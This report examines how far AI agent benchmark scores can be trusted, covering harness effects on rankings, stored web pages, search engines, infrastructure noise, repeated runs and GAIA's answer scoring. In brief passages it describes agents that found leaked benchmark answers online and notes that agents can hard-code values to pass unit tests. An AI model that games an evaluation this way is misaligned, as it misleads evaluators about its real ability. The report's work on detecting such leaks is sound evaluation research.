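If scores follow a normal distribution, a test with a reliability of 0.48 would put two randomly chosen models in the correct order about 74% of the time. At 0.78, this rises to about 84%. The correct order means the order across all tasks and harnesses like those in the test, so a high figure does not show that the tasks measure anything useful.

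The formula also helps explain why the studies disagree. With everything else in the 50-task, one-harness example unchanged, reliability falls to 0.19 if the models are closer together (σ²<sub>M</sub> = 0.25) and rises to 0.79 if they are further apart (σ²<sub>M</sub> = 4). Zhang and colleagues chose three closely matched models, while Liu and Han's seven included some much stronger than others.

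A ranking of complete agents needs a different formula, because a harness that suits its model is now part of what the evaluator wants to measure:

(σ²<sub>M</sub> + σ²<sub>A</sub> + σ²<sub>MA</sub>) / (σ²<sub>M</sub> + σ²<sub>A</sub> + σ²<sub>MA</sub> + (σ²<sub>IM</sub> + σ²<sub>IA</sub> + σ²<sub>IMA,e</sub>)/*n*<sub>i</sub>)

Here σ²<sub>A</sub> is the variance between harnesses in general, and σ²<sub>IA</sub> measures how much their relative performance changes from task to task. If both are also 1, a test with 50 tasks has a reliability of 3 / (3 + 5.29/50), or 0.97. The same leaderboard could therefore be very reliable for ranking products but unreliable for ranking the models inside them.

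### Results from nine benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues applied the method to 29,923 runs from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, covering 54 models and 13 harnesses. They counted each level of reasoning effort as a separate model. The table gives their central estimates:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Harnesses | Complete agents | Models alone | Models alone, with endless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
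| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
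| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Rankings of complete agents were highly reliable on all nine benchmarks, with reliability between 0.935 and 0.994. For rankings of the models alone, reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding tasks without limit would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10, with the largest gain on τ-bench Airline. Model rankings were least reliable on Online Mind2Web, where Claude and OpenAI models did well in different harnesses. That benchmark has 300 tasks, nearly seven times as many as CORE-Bench Hard, where model rankings were most reliable.

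The team also estimated how well two harnesses would agree if both tested the same models on the same tasks. The estimates ran from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The CORE-Bench Hard estimate can be high even though Claude Opus 4.5's score on that benchmark jumped from 42% to 78% in Claude Code. The estimate describes the general order of 34 models with widely varying scores, and one model can move a long way without changing most of that order.

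These numbers are based on little data. Each benchmark has only two or three harnesses, and 11 of the 13 harnesses appear on just one benchmark. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, 13 models and two harnesses produced 14 pairings, so just one model ran in both. The estimate for USACO therefore depends heavily on the statistical model's starting assumptions. The 95% interval for agreement between harnesses on Online Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, or from almost no agreement to a moderate amount. The finding that models are harder to rank than complete agents is much better supported than any particular figure for the models.

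Studies also usually compare a specialised harness with a general-purpose one, so the harnesses are not a random sample. Liu and Han's results suggest that model rankings might agree better across several good general-purpose harnesses.

### Many benchmarks in one harness

Zhang and colleagues doubt that adding benchmarks will average out the effects of harnesses, because each benchmark tends to come with its own undisclosed harness. Hardy and colleagues are more optimistic about combining benchmarks to produce a general ranking of models. For the same total number of tasks, they project a reliability of about 0.44 from a single benchmark and 0.75 from all nine.

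Their estimates suggest a reason. The variance from models suiting particular harnesses across benchmarks is about 0.13, while the variance from models suiting them only on particular benchmarks is about 0.30. A harness that helps a model with web tasks may not help it with coding, so some of these advantages should cancel out across benchmarks. This favours designs like UniACE, which puts many benchmarks into one harness, over a large test of a single skill. Adding benchmarks would not remove the advantages that hold across all of them.

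Hardy and colleagues checked their combined ranking against four benchmarks they had left out. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Their ranking averaged 0.789, compared with 0.463 for a simple average of the original scores. But three of the four checks involved only six or seven models, and none of the differences was statistically clear.

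### What a test in one harness establishes

A team that has already chosen a harness can learn which model does better in it by testing in that harness alone, given enough tasks and repeated runs. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports a test in which four models had to follow a bank's conduct rules in five harnesses. The model qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first when the harness included a reviewer, with 93.6% of cases correct, and last when it had to search for the rules, with 82.1%. The intervals for neighbouring models overlap, so the exact ranks are uncertain, but this model's drop of 11.5 points is statistically significant. A bank that planned to use the search-based harness would have good reason to avoid this model, even though a bank using the harness with a reviewer might reasonably choose it.

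A test in one harness cannot establish that the winner is the better model in general. A large lead makes this more likely, and Claude Opus 5.5 led by at least 11 of 45 tasks in all three of Liu and Han's harnesses. But no margin guarantees it, since GPT-4o lost a 41-point lead on τ-bench Retail and Claude Opus 4.8 lost a lead of nearly 14 points on *PolyWorkBench*. When a strong model does unexpectedly badly, the evaluator should check for formatting errors, cut-off replies or early stopping before concluding that it lacks the ability.

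Running the test in a second harness is a more direct check, and it need not double the cost if the evaluator uses fewer tasks in each. The second harness should present tools and manage text differently from the first, since two nearly identical harnesses would probably favour the same models. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve other agents' harnesses, ranks five models in both OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. The models in the middle changed places between the two, and the averaged results separated only seven of the ten pairs of models. Reporting the other three pairs as ties is more accurate than using the order from either harness alone.

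## How far do fixed tools and stored web pages make results repeatable?

Before calling two models tied, an evaluator needs to know how far a score moves when one model takes the same test twice. A score can change between runs for at least six reasons:

| What changes | What an evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| Web pages change, disappear or block the agent | Store the pages |
| The search engine ranks results differently | Run a named search engine over a fixed collection of documents |
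| The harness or other software updates itself | Fix the version of every program |
| Machines differ in memory, speed or operating system | Use the same machine settings for every run |
| The provider alters the model behind the same name | Run downloaded weights or, failing that, record the date |
| The model's choice of words is partly random | Repeat the run and report the spread |

The evaluator can largely control the first four, but not the fifth when the model runs on its maker's servers. Nothing removes the sixth completely.

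### Live pages and stored pages

In UniACE, Zhu and colleagues compared live web access with snapshots. They used the web-search questions from BFCL and the research tasks from MultiAgentBench, a benchmark for teams of agents. They built the snapshots from the reference sources supplied with each benchmark and checked the copies by hand. The table also gives each model's score in the benchmark's original harness.

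| Benchmark | Model | Original harness | Shared harness, live web | Shared harness, stored pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.5% | 24.5% | 59.0% |
| BFCL | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| MultiAgentBench | Llama-3.1-70B | 80.8% | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| MultiAgentBench | GPT-4o-mini | 84.1% | 30.6% | 68.3% |

Stored pages raised all four scores by 7.0 to 37.7 points. The transcripts show three problems with live runs. Some reference pages had become unavailable, some sites returned empty or garbled text to automated visitors, and some pages contained enough advertising and menu text to use up the token budget. On BFCL, Qwen3-30B-A3B took an average of 4.3 steps in both conditions but read 126,900 tokens with live pages and 16,900 with stored ones. Surplus text can't explain the largest gain, which was GPT-4o-mini's, because that model read about the same amount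 in both conditions.

Zhu and colleagues warn that these gains do not isolate the effect of a changing web. Storing the pages also changes which documents an agent can reach and how the text looks. An agent that searches only reference sources encounters fewer irrelevant pages, so part of the gain may come from an easier search. The comparison also uses average scores, so it doesn't show how much more closely repeated runs would agree.

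The switch to stored pages changed the gaps between models too. On BFCL, Gemini's lead over Qwen shrank from 46.5 points to 19.5. On MultiAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini's lead over Llama grew from 4.3 points to 35.0. The leader on each benchmark stayed the same, but the change in its lead could affect an evaluator's decision about whether the better model was worth a higher price.

### A fixed collection and a named search engine

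Another way to replace the live web is to give agents a large collection of documents, including many that don't help. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find on the web. The team gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked for web pages that supported the answer. The model failed on 124 questions, and the team dropped another 137 because it could not download every page o3 cited. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions and kept 830.

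To make the search difficult, the team had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones and added the pages that Google returned for the simpler ones. The collection has 100,195 documents. Each question has on average about six documents with evidence and 76 chosen as distractions.

A third method, AstaBench's limit on publication dates, suits scientific papers better than ordinary web pages, which people can edit without changing the date.

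A fixed collection still needs a search engine, and the choice of engine has a large effect on results. Chen and colleagues kept the questions, documents and instructions the same and compared BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that compares meanings.

| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
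| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% |

The better engine raised these scores by about 10 to 22 points. The top three models kept their order, but among the other five, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to last and Claude Sonnet 4 rose from last to first. With 830 questions, the gap between those two models is about 2.6 standard errors with BM25 and 3.5 with the better engine, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro made only six or seven searches per question, the fewest of the eight models, which may be why it gained least.

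GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions when given all the evidence documents. Its low score with BM25 is therefore mostly due to a failure to find the right documents, which is partly due to the search engine.

Studies can use the same benchmark with different documents or tools. *RIVO* (2026) adds 30,206 documents to the BrowseComp-Plus collection, for a total of 130,401. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) keeps the original documents but lets agents search them with command-line tools instead of a search index. Both are reasonable experiments, but readers can't compare their scores directly with those in the table. Chen and colleagues also mark the answers with GPT-4.1, which its maker could change or withdraw.

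### What stored pages cost in realism

BrowseComp-Plus leaves out about a third of the original questions, including those that depend on pages a program couldn't download. A person doing research would still have to deal with such pages. The standard search tool shows only the first 512 tokens of five documents at a time. When the team let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, as an ordinary browser does, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

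The collection is also tiny compared with the web. To test whether this mattered, Chen and colleagues added educational web pages until it held 9,771,311 documents. By their own counts this is nearly a hundredfold increase, though they call it tenfold. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the neural search engine and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25, which cut the neural engine's lead from 6.9 points to 1.7. The neural engine stayed ahead, and the team concludes that the smaller collection is adequate. However, they tested only two weak models, each of which made fewer than two searches per question, so the result is weak evidence about GPT-5, which made more than 20.

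Fixed tools and stored pages remove some obstacles, and whether that matters depends on the purpose of the test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports at least one environmental barrier, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks. Such barriers add noise when comparing models, but a research agent working on the live web needs to recover from dead links. A stored page also can't show today's price or accept a booking.

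Another drawback of stored pages is that newer models are more likely to have seen them, or the facts in them, during training. A test that stays the same for years may therefore gradually come to measure what models remember.

### Agents that find the answers online

An agent with live search may find the benchmark itself. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports eight cases in its logs where agents found a stored answer to a task from AssistantBench, a set of multi-step web tasks. The answers were either in the dataset's copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, or in a preprint.

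In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of leak. The search results may include a link to the benchmark or to an exam website, a page may repeat the wording of the question without the answer, or a page may contain both the question and the answer. The team looked for all three in six sets of medical questions, mainly using Tongyi Deep Research, an open research agent.

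The agent retrieved a page containing both the question and its answer for about 1% of questions on MedXpertQA and 24% on MedMCQA, an older set from Indian medical entrance exams. On MedQA, the share of working answers that were correct rose from 8% on the turn when the agent found such a page to 90% one turn later, counting turns without an answer as wrong.

Overall scores changed much less, because the agent could answer many of these questions anyway. Without the leaked questions, its MedMCQA score would fall from 87.3% to about 85%. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without. A high leak rate makes a score hard to interpret, but it doesn't mean that most of the correct answers depended on leaks.

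Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4%, based on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This appears to be the difference between the score on all the questions (24.8%) and the score on those with no suspicious address in their search results (20.8%). The comparison is valid only if the two groups are equally difficult. The detector found leaked answers for only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most two points, so the 4% figure is probably too high unless the detector missed several leaks.

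Evaluators can look for suspicious web addresses or block them, but both methods miss some leaks. Han and colleagues, who described the problem in 2025, searched for leaks by looking for Hugging Face addresses, but Wang and colleagues found that answers also appear on forums and exam-preparation sites. They also found that a suspicious address does not reliably show whether the agent benefited. On two of the six question sets, the agent did worse when a suspicious address appeared than when none did.

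Anthropic blocks a list of sites when it runs BrowseComp. According to a correction to its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an improved leak detection method flagged 11 problems that a multi-agent version of the model had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic extended the list and ran those problems again. The agent still solved eight, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The effect was small, but the first version of the detection method had missed these leaks, and a list can block only the sites that somebody has already found. Blocking a large site such as GitHub would also remove pages that an agent might legitimately need.

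Wang and colleagues recommend making every agent search the same isolated collection. This protects better against leaks, provided the collection doesn't contain the sources of the questions. Valyu, a research agent that seems to search curated sources, had a leak rate of zero on MedQA but 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from abstracts in the medical database PubMed.

### Machines, software and providers

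Even when a coding agent doesn't need the web, its score can depend on the machine that runs its programs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a difference of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources (p < 0.01). Leading models are often only a few points apart on such leaderboards, so more computing resources could move a model up several places.

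A later release, Terminal-Bench 4.0, uses Anthropic's method to choose limits on time, processors and memory. The developers first ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then looked for a reasonable setting that did not affect the scores. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0.

Tasks that depend on outside software can also change after their release. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, list this among the defects that agent benchmarks accumulate, along with faulty instructions and tests. They found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Their repairs, released as version 2.1, raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but hardly changed the ranking (the old and new orders had a correlation of 0.958). Someone who compared a score on 2.0 with a later score on 2.1 could therefore mistake the effect of the repairs for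 progress in the agents.

Less obvious details of the set-up can also influence an agent. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test that gave four models the same prompts on Linux and Windows. Several chose Microsoft's .NET on Windows but Python or Node.js on Linux for the same task. Another test checked which cloud service agents would choose by default, but the user name on the machine was "azureuser" and appeared in every file path. The agent chose Azure, Microsoft's own service, and the testers couldn't tell whether the name had influenced it. These are anecdotes without scores, but the precautions take little effort. Microsoft advises using neutral folder names, fixing software versions, and recording the full set-up with each result.

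Evaluators have the least control over models that run on a provider's servers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that some providers replace a model's weights without changing its name. Services that pass requests on to other companies may also supply versions that store the weights at different numerical precisions, which can change the model's replies. Providers can also withdraw settings, and several harnesses broke when OpenAI stopped accepting one for o3 and o4-mini.

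Downloading a model's weights prevents the model from being replaced without the evaluator's knowledge, but few companies release the weights of their best models. When the weights are unavailable, an evaluator can record the date and repeat a few old runs before each new comparison. A clear shift in those scores would show that something had changed but would not identify the cause.

### Repeated runs and error bars

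Evaluators often set a model's temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most likely next token. Some current models don't allow this. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 rejected the setting.

Even where a model accepts the setting, its runs still differ. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. A model's score on one pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the pass. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Changing web pages are an unlikely cause, because the tasks are fixed coding problems. An improvement of two or three points reported from one pass may therefore be noise.

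The swings are larger in small tests. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on the same 15 retail tasks from τ-bench, with the same harness and settings. It scored 0.733 the first time and 0.867 the second, because two tasks went from failure to success and the other 13 had the same result. That 13-point difference is two-thirds of the 20-point gap between the model's best and worst harnesses in the study, so the team presents its harness comparison as estimates rather than a formal test.

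A standard error shows how precise such a score is. If a model attempts each of *n* tasks *R* times, the standard error is approximately

SE = √[(*V*<sub>task</sub> + *V*<sub>run</sub>/*R*) / *n*].

*V*<sub>task</sub> is the variance in the model's chance of success from task to task, and *V*<sub>run</sub> is the average variance between runs of the same task. If two passes through the test disagree on a share *d* of the tasks, *V*<sub>run</sub> is about *d*/2.

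Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time on 500 tasks, and two passes disagree on 20% of them. *V*<sub>run</sub> is then 0.10 and *V*<sub>task</sub> is 0.14. The standard error is 2.2 points with one pass and 1.8 with five, and more passes cannot bring it below 1.7. An evaluator who cares only about these 500 tasks can drop *V*<sub>task</sub>, which lowers the standard error to 1.4 points with one pass and 0.6 with five. Repetition therefore helps show whether the same test would give the same score, but predicting performance on other tasks requires more tasks.

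The 13-point difference on τ-bench is also unsurprising under this formula, because two passes that disagree on 2 of 15 tasks would typically score about nine points apart. A 95% interval, about two standard errors on each side of a score, makes this kind of uncertainty visible on a leaderboard.

Some benchmarks let the agent vary between runs and fix everything else. In *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), agents adjust a faulty computer model of a solar power plant until it passes eight tests. The benchmark fixes the case, the permitted changes and the simulator's settings, and gives each AI model ten independent runs. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded every time, and Haiku 4.5 succeeded nine times. Ten runs are too few to show whether the models differ in reliability, because an agent with a true success rate of 90% would succeed ten times in a row about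 35% of the time.

Repeated runs can also reveal differences that don't show up in an average. On a data-extraction benchmark built by Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, GPT-5 averaged 0.930 over 50 runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.924. But in the worst fifth of their runs, GPT-5 averaged 0.720 and Haiku 0.799. A company that needs to avoid very bad results might therefore prefer Haiku.

### What benchmark papers disclose

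Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) audited benchmark papers in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after seeing two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. They spent an afternoon with the reports and the code and still didn't know which score to cite.

They examined the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks that don't involve agents, such as the MMLU exam questions. An auditor gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five areas:

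| Area | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Version, tasks and scorer | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Types of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average score per paper | 0.38 | 0.66 |

SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest, at 0.20 each, and AgentBench scored highest of the agent benchmarks, at 0.70. None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models or identified its software environment by a digest, a code computed from the contents that changes if anything inside changes. Some gave a named version instead, but a developer can change the contents without changing the name.

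In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's figures, the harness category, which applies only to agents, slightly raises the agent average, which would be 0.36 without it. They suggest that the category lowers the average, but the gap comes from the other categories, especially cost and the description of the benchmark itself.

The audit is a pilot in which one auditor read each paper once. Moghadasi and Ghaderi estimate that another auditor might change two or three of the marks. Changing three marks by half a point would move the agent average by only about 0.04, so the gap would probably remain, but four static benchmarks are too few to represent their field. The marks measure only what the original papers disclose. They do not assess the quality of the experiments or cover later reports that use the same benchmarks.

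Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, and they think automatic records would help more than stricter peer review. They have released a standard form for those records. They have also released changes of about 30 lines each that make two open-source harnesses write a record after every run.

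## Does a required answer format test the task or the formatting?

A full record of a run shows what the agent did, but the score also depends on how the scorer reads the agent's answer. When the answer has a fixed format, the scorer is usually a short program, and anyone with the code can work out which answers it will accept. GAIA's scoring code is public, and some of the answers it accepts and rejects are surprising.

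### How GAIA marks an answer

Mialon and colleagues instruct the model to report its thoughts, then write "FINAL ANSWER" followed by a number, a comma-separated list or as few words as possible. Numbers should have no commas or units, and words should have no articles or abbreviations, unless otherwise specified.

Teams that enter the GAIA leaderboard submit a file with one field for the answer and an optional field for the reasoning. The scoring program, available on Hugging Face, checks only the answer field. Each team must therefore use its own software to separate the answer from the reasoning, and a team that left the words "FINAL ANSWER" in the answer field would score zero.

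The program picks one of three rules, depending on the stored answer:

| Stored answer | What the program does | When the answer passes |
|---|---|---|
| A number | Removes dollar signs, percent signs and commas, then reads what is left as a number | The two numbers are equal |
| A list (anything with a comma or semicolon) | Splits both answers at every comma and semicolon | Both have the same number of items, and every item matches |
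| Other text | Removes spaces and punctuation and ignores capitals | The remaining letters and digits are identical |

One GAIA question asks how many people enrolled in a clinical trial on acne and the bacterium *H. pylori*, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health. The stored answer is 90. Four invented agents might do as follows:

| Answer | How the agent got it | What the program finds | Mark |
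|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Found the trial's page | 90 equals 90 | Right |
| 90 patients | Found the trial's page | Not a number, because the word "patients" remains | Wrong |
| 60 | Read the page of a different trial | 60 does not equal 90 | Wrong |
| 90 | Guessed a round number | 90 equals 90 | Right |

The second agent did the research but broke the rule against units, while the fourth did no research. An answer of "$90" would also pass, even though the question asks for a number of patients. If the mountain question were part of GAIA, the program would accept "3,408" with its comma but reject "3,408 m" because of the "m".

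Commas cause more trouble in lists. Another GAIA question asks for an astronaut's last name and his minutes in space, separated by a semicolon, with commas as thousands separators. The stored answer is "White; 5876". An agent that follows the instruction and answers "White; 5,876" fails, because the program splits its answer into three items and the stored answer into two. It would pass if it left out the comma, contrary to the instruction.

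The rule for text can let a wrong answer through. In *Mistake in gaia's scoring function*, the Hugging Face user amedhat pointed to a question in which the agent must find the word breaks in a string of letters that spells "The seagull glided peacefully to my chair." Since the program deletes all spaces, an agent could copy the string from the question unchanged and get full marks. One of GAIA's maintainers first replied that this was not an issue, then agreed that the team had missed this question when it designed the program.

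Two odd questions out of 466 would hardly have mattered when the best systems scored 15%. By June 2026, the top entry on the leaderboard scored 93.36%, missing about 20 of the 300 private questions. At that level, a few marking errors could change the order of the leading systems.

### Other ways to mark

Exact matching is only one way to mark a run automatically, and the alternatives make different mistakes:

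| Method | What the scorer examines | How good work can fail | How bad work can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The final answer | It has an extra word or unit | The agent guesses |
| Final state | The database after the run | The agent finds an acceptable solution that differs from the expected one | The agent makes the right change but misinforms the customer |
| Unit tests | What the agent's code does when it runs | The tests require a detail that the task never mentioned | The agent writes in values that satisfy the tests |
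| Model as judge | The meaning of the answer | The judge misunderstands it | The judge falls for confident wording |

Checking the final state avoids most problems of wording, because a refund is either in the database or not, but the score then depends on the reference solution. In UniACE, Zhu and colleagues compare the result with a single reference solution, so an agent that solved the customer's problem in another legitimate way could fail, as Opus 4.5 did when it used a loophole in the airline's policy. If the reply is scored too, wording becomes a problem again.

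Mialon and colleagues chose exact matching partly because they distrusted model judges. They argued that a judge has to be more capable than the model it marks, which rules out marking the newest models. They also argued that judges have subtle biases, such as preferring the first option. The first objection is much weaker when the judge has the stored answer, since it only has to decide whether two answers, such as "90 patients" and "90", mean the same thing. The judges that Zhu and colleagues tested on tasks of this kind agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other.

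### How a better model can score lower

Suppose model A solves 75% of the tasks and obeys the format 90% of the time, while model B solves 70% and obeys the format 99% of the time. If an answer in the wrong format gets no marks, their scores are

A: 0.75 × 0.90 = 67.5%

B: 0.70 × 0.99 = 69.3%.

Model B comes out ahead even though model A solves more tasks.

The multiplication assumes that a model is as likely to break the format on a task it has solved as on one it hasn't. A's score would stay at 75% if all its format errors fell on tasks it had failed anyway, and would drop to 65% if they all fell on tasks it had solved. Format errors lower the score only on solved tasks, so to beat B, A would need to follow the format on more than 92.4% of the tasks it solves.

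### What format errors cost in practice

A figure from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* seems to suggest that the cost is enormous. On AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, agents broke an explicit instruction in their final answer in over 60% of the tasks they failed. A closer look at what *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* counted makes the figure less alarming:

| Benchmark | What counted as a broken instruction | Share of failed tasks | Share of successful tasks |
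|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | An answer without evidence for everything in it | 67.0% | 44.7% |
| CORE-Bench | Wrong labels or types of data in the results file | 62.8% | 28.1% |
| SciCode | Final code with prose or syntax errors in it | 10.5% | 0% |

The typical violation on AssistantBench was poor research rather than poor formatting. The agent made an unsupported claim, such as naming the nearest bar and saying it had wheelchair access without checking. The CORE-Bench and SciCode violations were closer to format errors, such as text where the file needed a number.

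People checked 49 of GPT-5's flags on AssistantBench and agreed with 87% of them, but on CORE-Bench they checked a different kind of flag. GPT-5 flagged more than a quarter of the successful CORE-Bench runs for a faulty results file, so either the marking program was more lenient than the instructions or GPT-5 flagged some good files.

The leaderboard's team does not claim that these errors caused the failures, because it could not rerun the tasks with the errors corrected. An agent that never got the code to run has no number to report and may write a sentence instead, and correcting the format of that answer would not make it right.

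UniACE provides better evidence of an effect on scores. The original harness for the database tasks in AgentBench, a collection of agent tests, had models write their actions as text, which a program tried to parse. Zhu and colleagues replaced this with structured tool calls but kept the same tools and marking rule. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, and judging by the logs, most of the gain seems to have come from fewer parsing failures. Llama-2-70B's score rose more, from 13.0% to 55.5%. The gap shrank from 23.7 points to 7.8, so about two thirds of GPT-3.5-Turbo's original lead depended on the harness.

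The prompts also changed, so the parsing may not explain all of this. Structured calls did not always help, and Llama-2-70B fell from 21.3% to 0.6% on a card game when it used them. Both models date from 2023, and Llama-2 had no training in tool calls. The errors were also in the format of actions during the run. Such errors can do more damage than an error in the final answer because the agent may lose several steps or never recover.

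Newer models can still be sensitive to notation. In *Notation Matters*, Kutschka and Geiger (2026) tested five configurations of open-weight models with JSON, the usual notation for tool calls, and with TOON and TRON, which are more compact. On one part of BFCL, Mistral-Small-24B scored 89% with JSON and 53% with TOON. In that experiment, the model still wrote its calls in JSON. Only the tool descriptions and results were in TOON, so the model did worse because it had to read TOON.

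That was the largest drop in the study, and the same model gained 13 points from TOON on another benchmark. When models also had to write their calls in TOON, most of them had trouble making several calls at once. In longer tasks, a call that the harness could not parse led to another round of reasoning, which used some of the tokens the compact notation was meant to save.

### Do format rules impair reasoning?

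In the cases so far, a program misread an answer or a model misread its tools. Some researchers suspect that a required format can also make a model worse at reasoning. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, gave five models the same problems under four conditions. In the loosest, the model answered in prose. In the second, it answered in prose and then converted its answer into a format such as JSON. In the third, the prompt required the format from the start. In the strictest, called JSON mode, the software let the model write only valid JSON.

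On reasoning tasks, accuracy generally fell as the rules became stricter. Tam and colleagues also compared prompts that asked for JSON in any form with prompts that specified the fields. These are the results for GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems:

| Model | Prose | JSON with any fields | JSON with set fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
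| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

Asking for JSON made little difference to three of the models, but specifying the fields lowered the scores of three of them by 26 to 63 points compared with prose. On classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases, JSON mode did about as well as prose and sometimes better. Tam and colleagues suggest that it helped by keeping the model to the permitted answers.

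One of the causes was the order of the fields, which had little to do with JSON itself. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the answer field before the reasoning field. Because a model generates its output in order, it produced the answer before any of the reasoning.

Tam and colleagues argue that unreadable answers were not the main problem, because Llama 3 8B scored 38 points lower on the letter task with JSON, although a parser could read nearly all of its answers. But in their data for Claude 3 Haiku, about 60% of the JSON answers on GSM8K had parsing errors, which could account for nearly all of its 63-point loss.

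Kurt quickly replied to the study in *Say What You Mean*, published by .txt, a company that sells software for structured output. According to dylancastillo.co's *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), the reply showed that the study's results for Llama 3 8B came mostly from poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the misuse of another model to extract answers. The dylancastillo.co post agrees that the study had major flaws but concludes that structured output can still hurt performance.

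Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini with a newer feature that guarantees the specified fields. It scored lower than in prose on GSM8K (91.7% compared with 94.6%) but higher on the letter task (86.1% compared with 83.1%). Neither difference means much, because prose scores varied by about four points with the wording of the prompt.

Later work suggests that room to reason matters most. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to add up the numbers for selected words. When DeepSeek-V3 had to answer immediately, it could not reliably complete even four steps in one reply. DeepSeek-R1, a version trained to reason before answering, completed over 100. R1's extra training may explain part of the difference, but requiring an immediate answer would clearly disadvantage a model on this kind of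 task.

The choice of notation seems to matter less. Kutschka and Geiger cite a 2026 study by McMillan that tested 11 models on database queries with four notations, in 9,649 trials. Notation had no significant effect on average accuracy, though individual models lost up to 7.7% or gained up to 2.7%. The gap between leading models and open ones was 21 points. Many current models reason before they write the visible answer, so the order of its fields should affect them much less than it affected GPT-3.5 Turbo.

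### How often do capable models break a format?

Several teams have found format errors to be rare. Mialon and colleagues reported in 2023 that models at the level of GPT-4 easily followed GAIA's format. The top score on GAIA is now 93.36%, so the best system fails less than 7% of the questions for any reason, including format errors. In *VMMU*, Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025) gave models 2,548 multiple-choice questions in Vietnamese and could extract an answer from leading models almost every time. Sinha and colleagues found that format errors were not the main reason models failed at long sums, even though the models tested had only 4 to 32 billion parameters.

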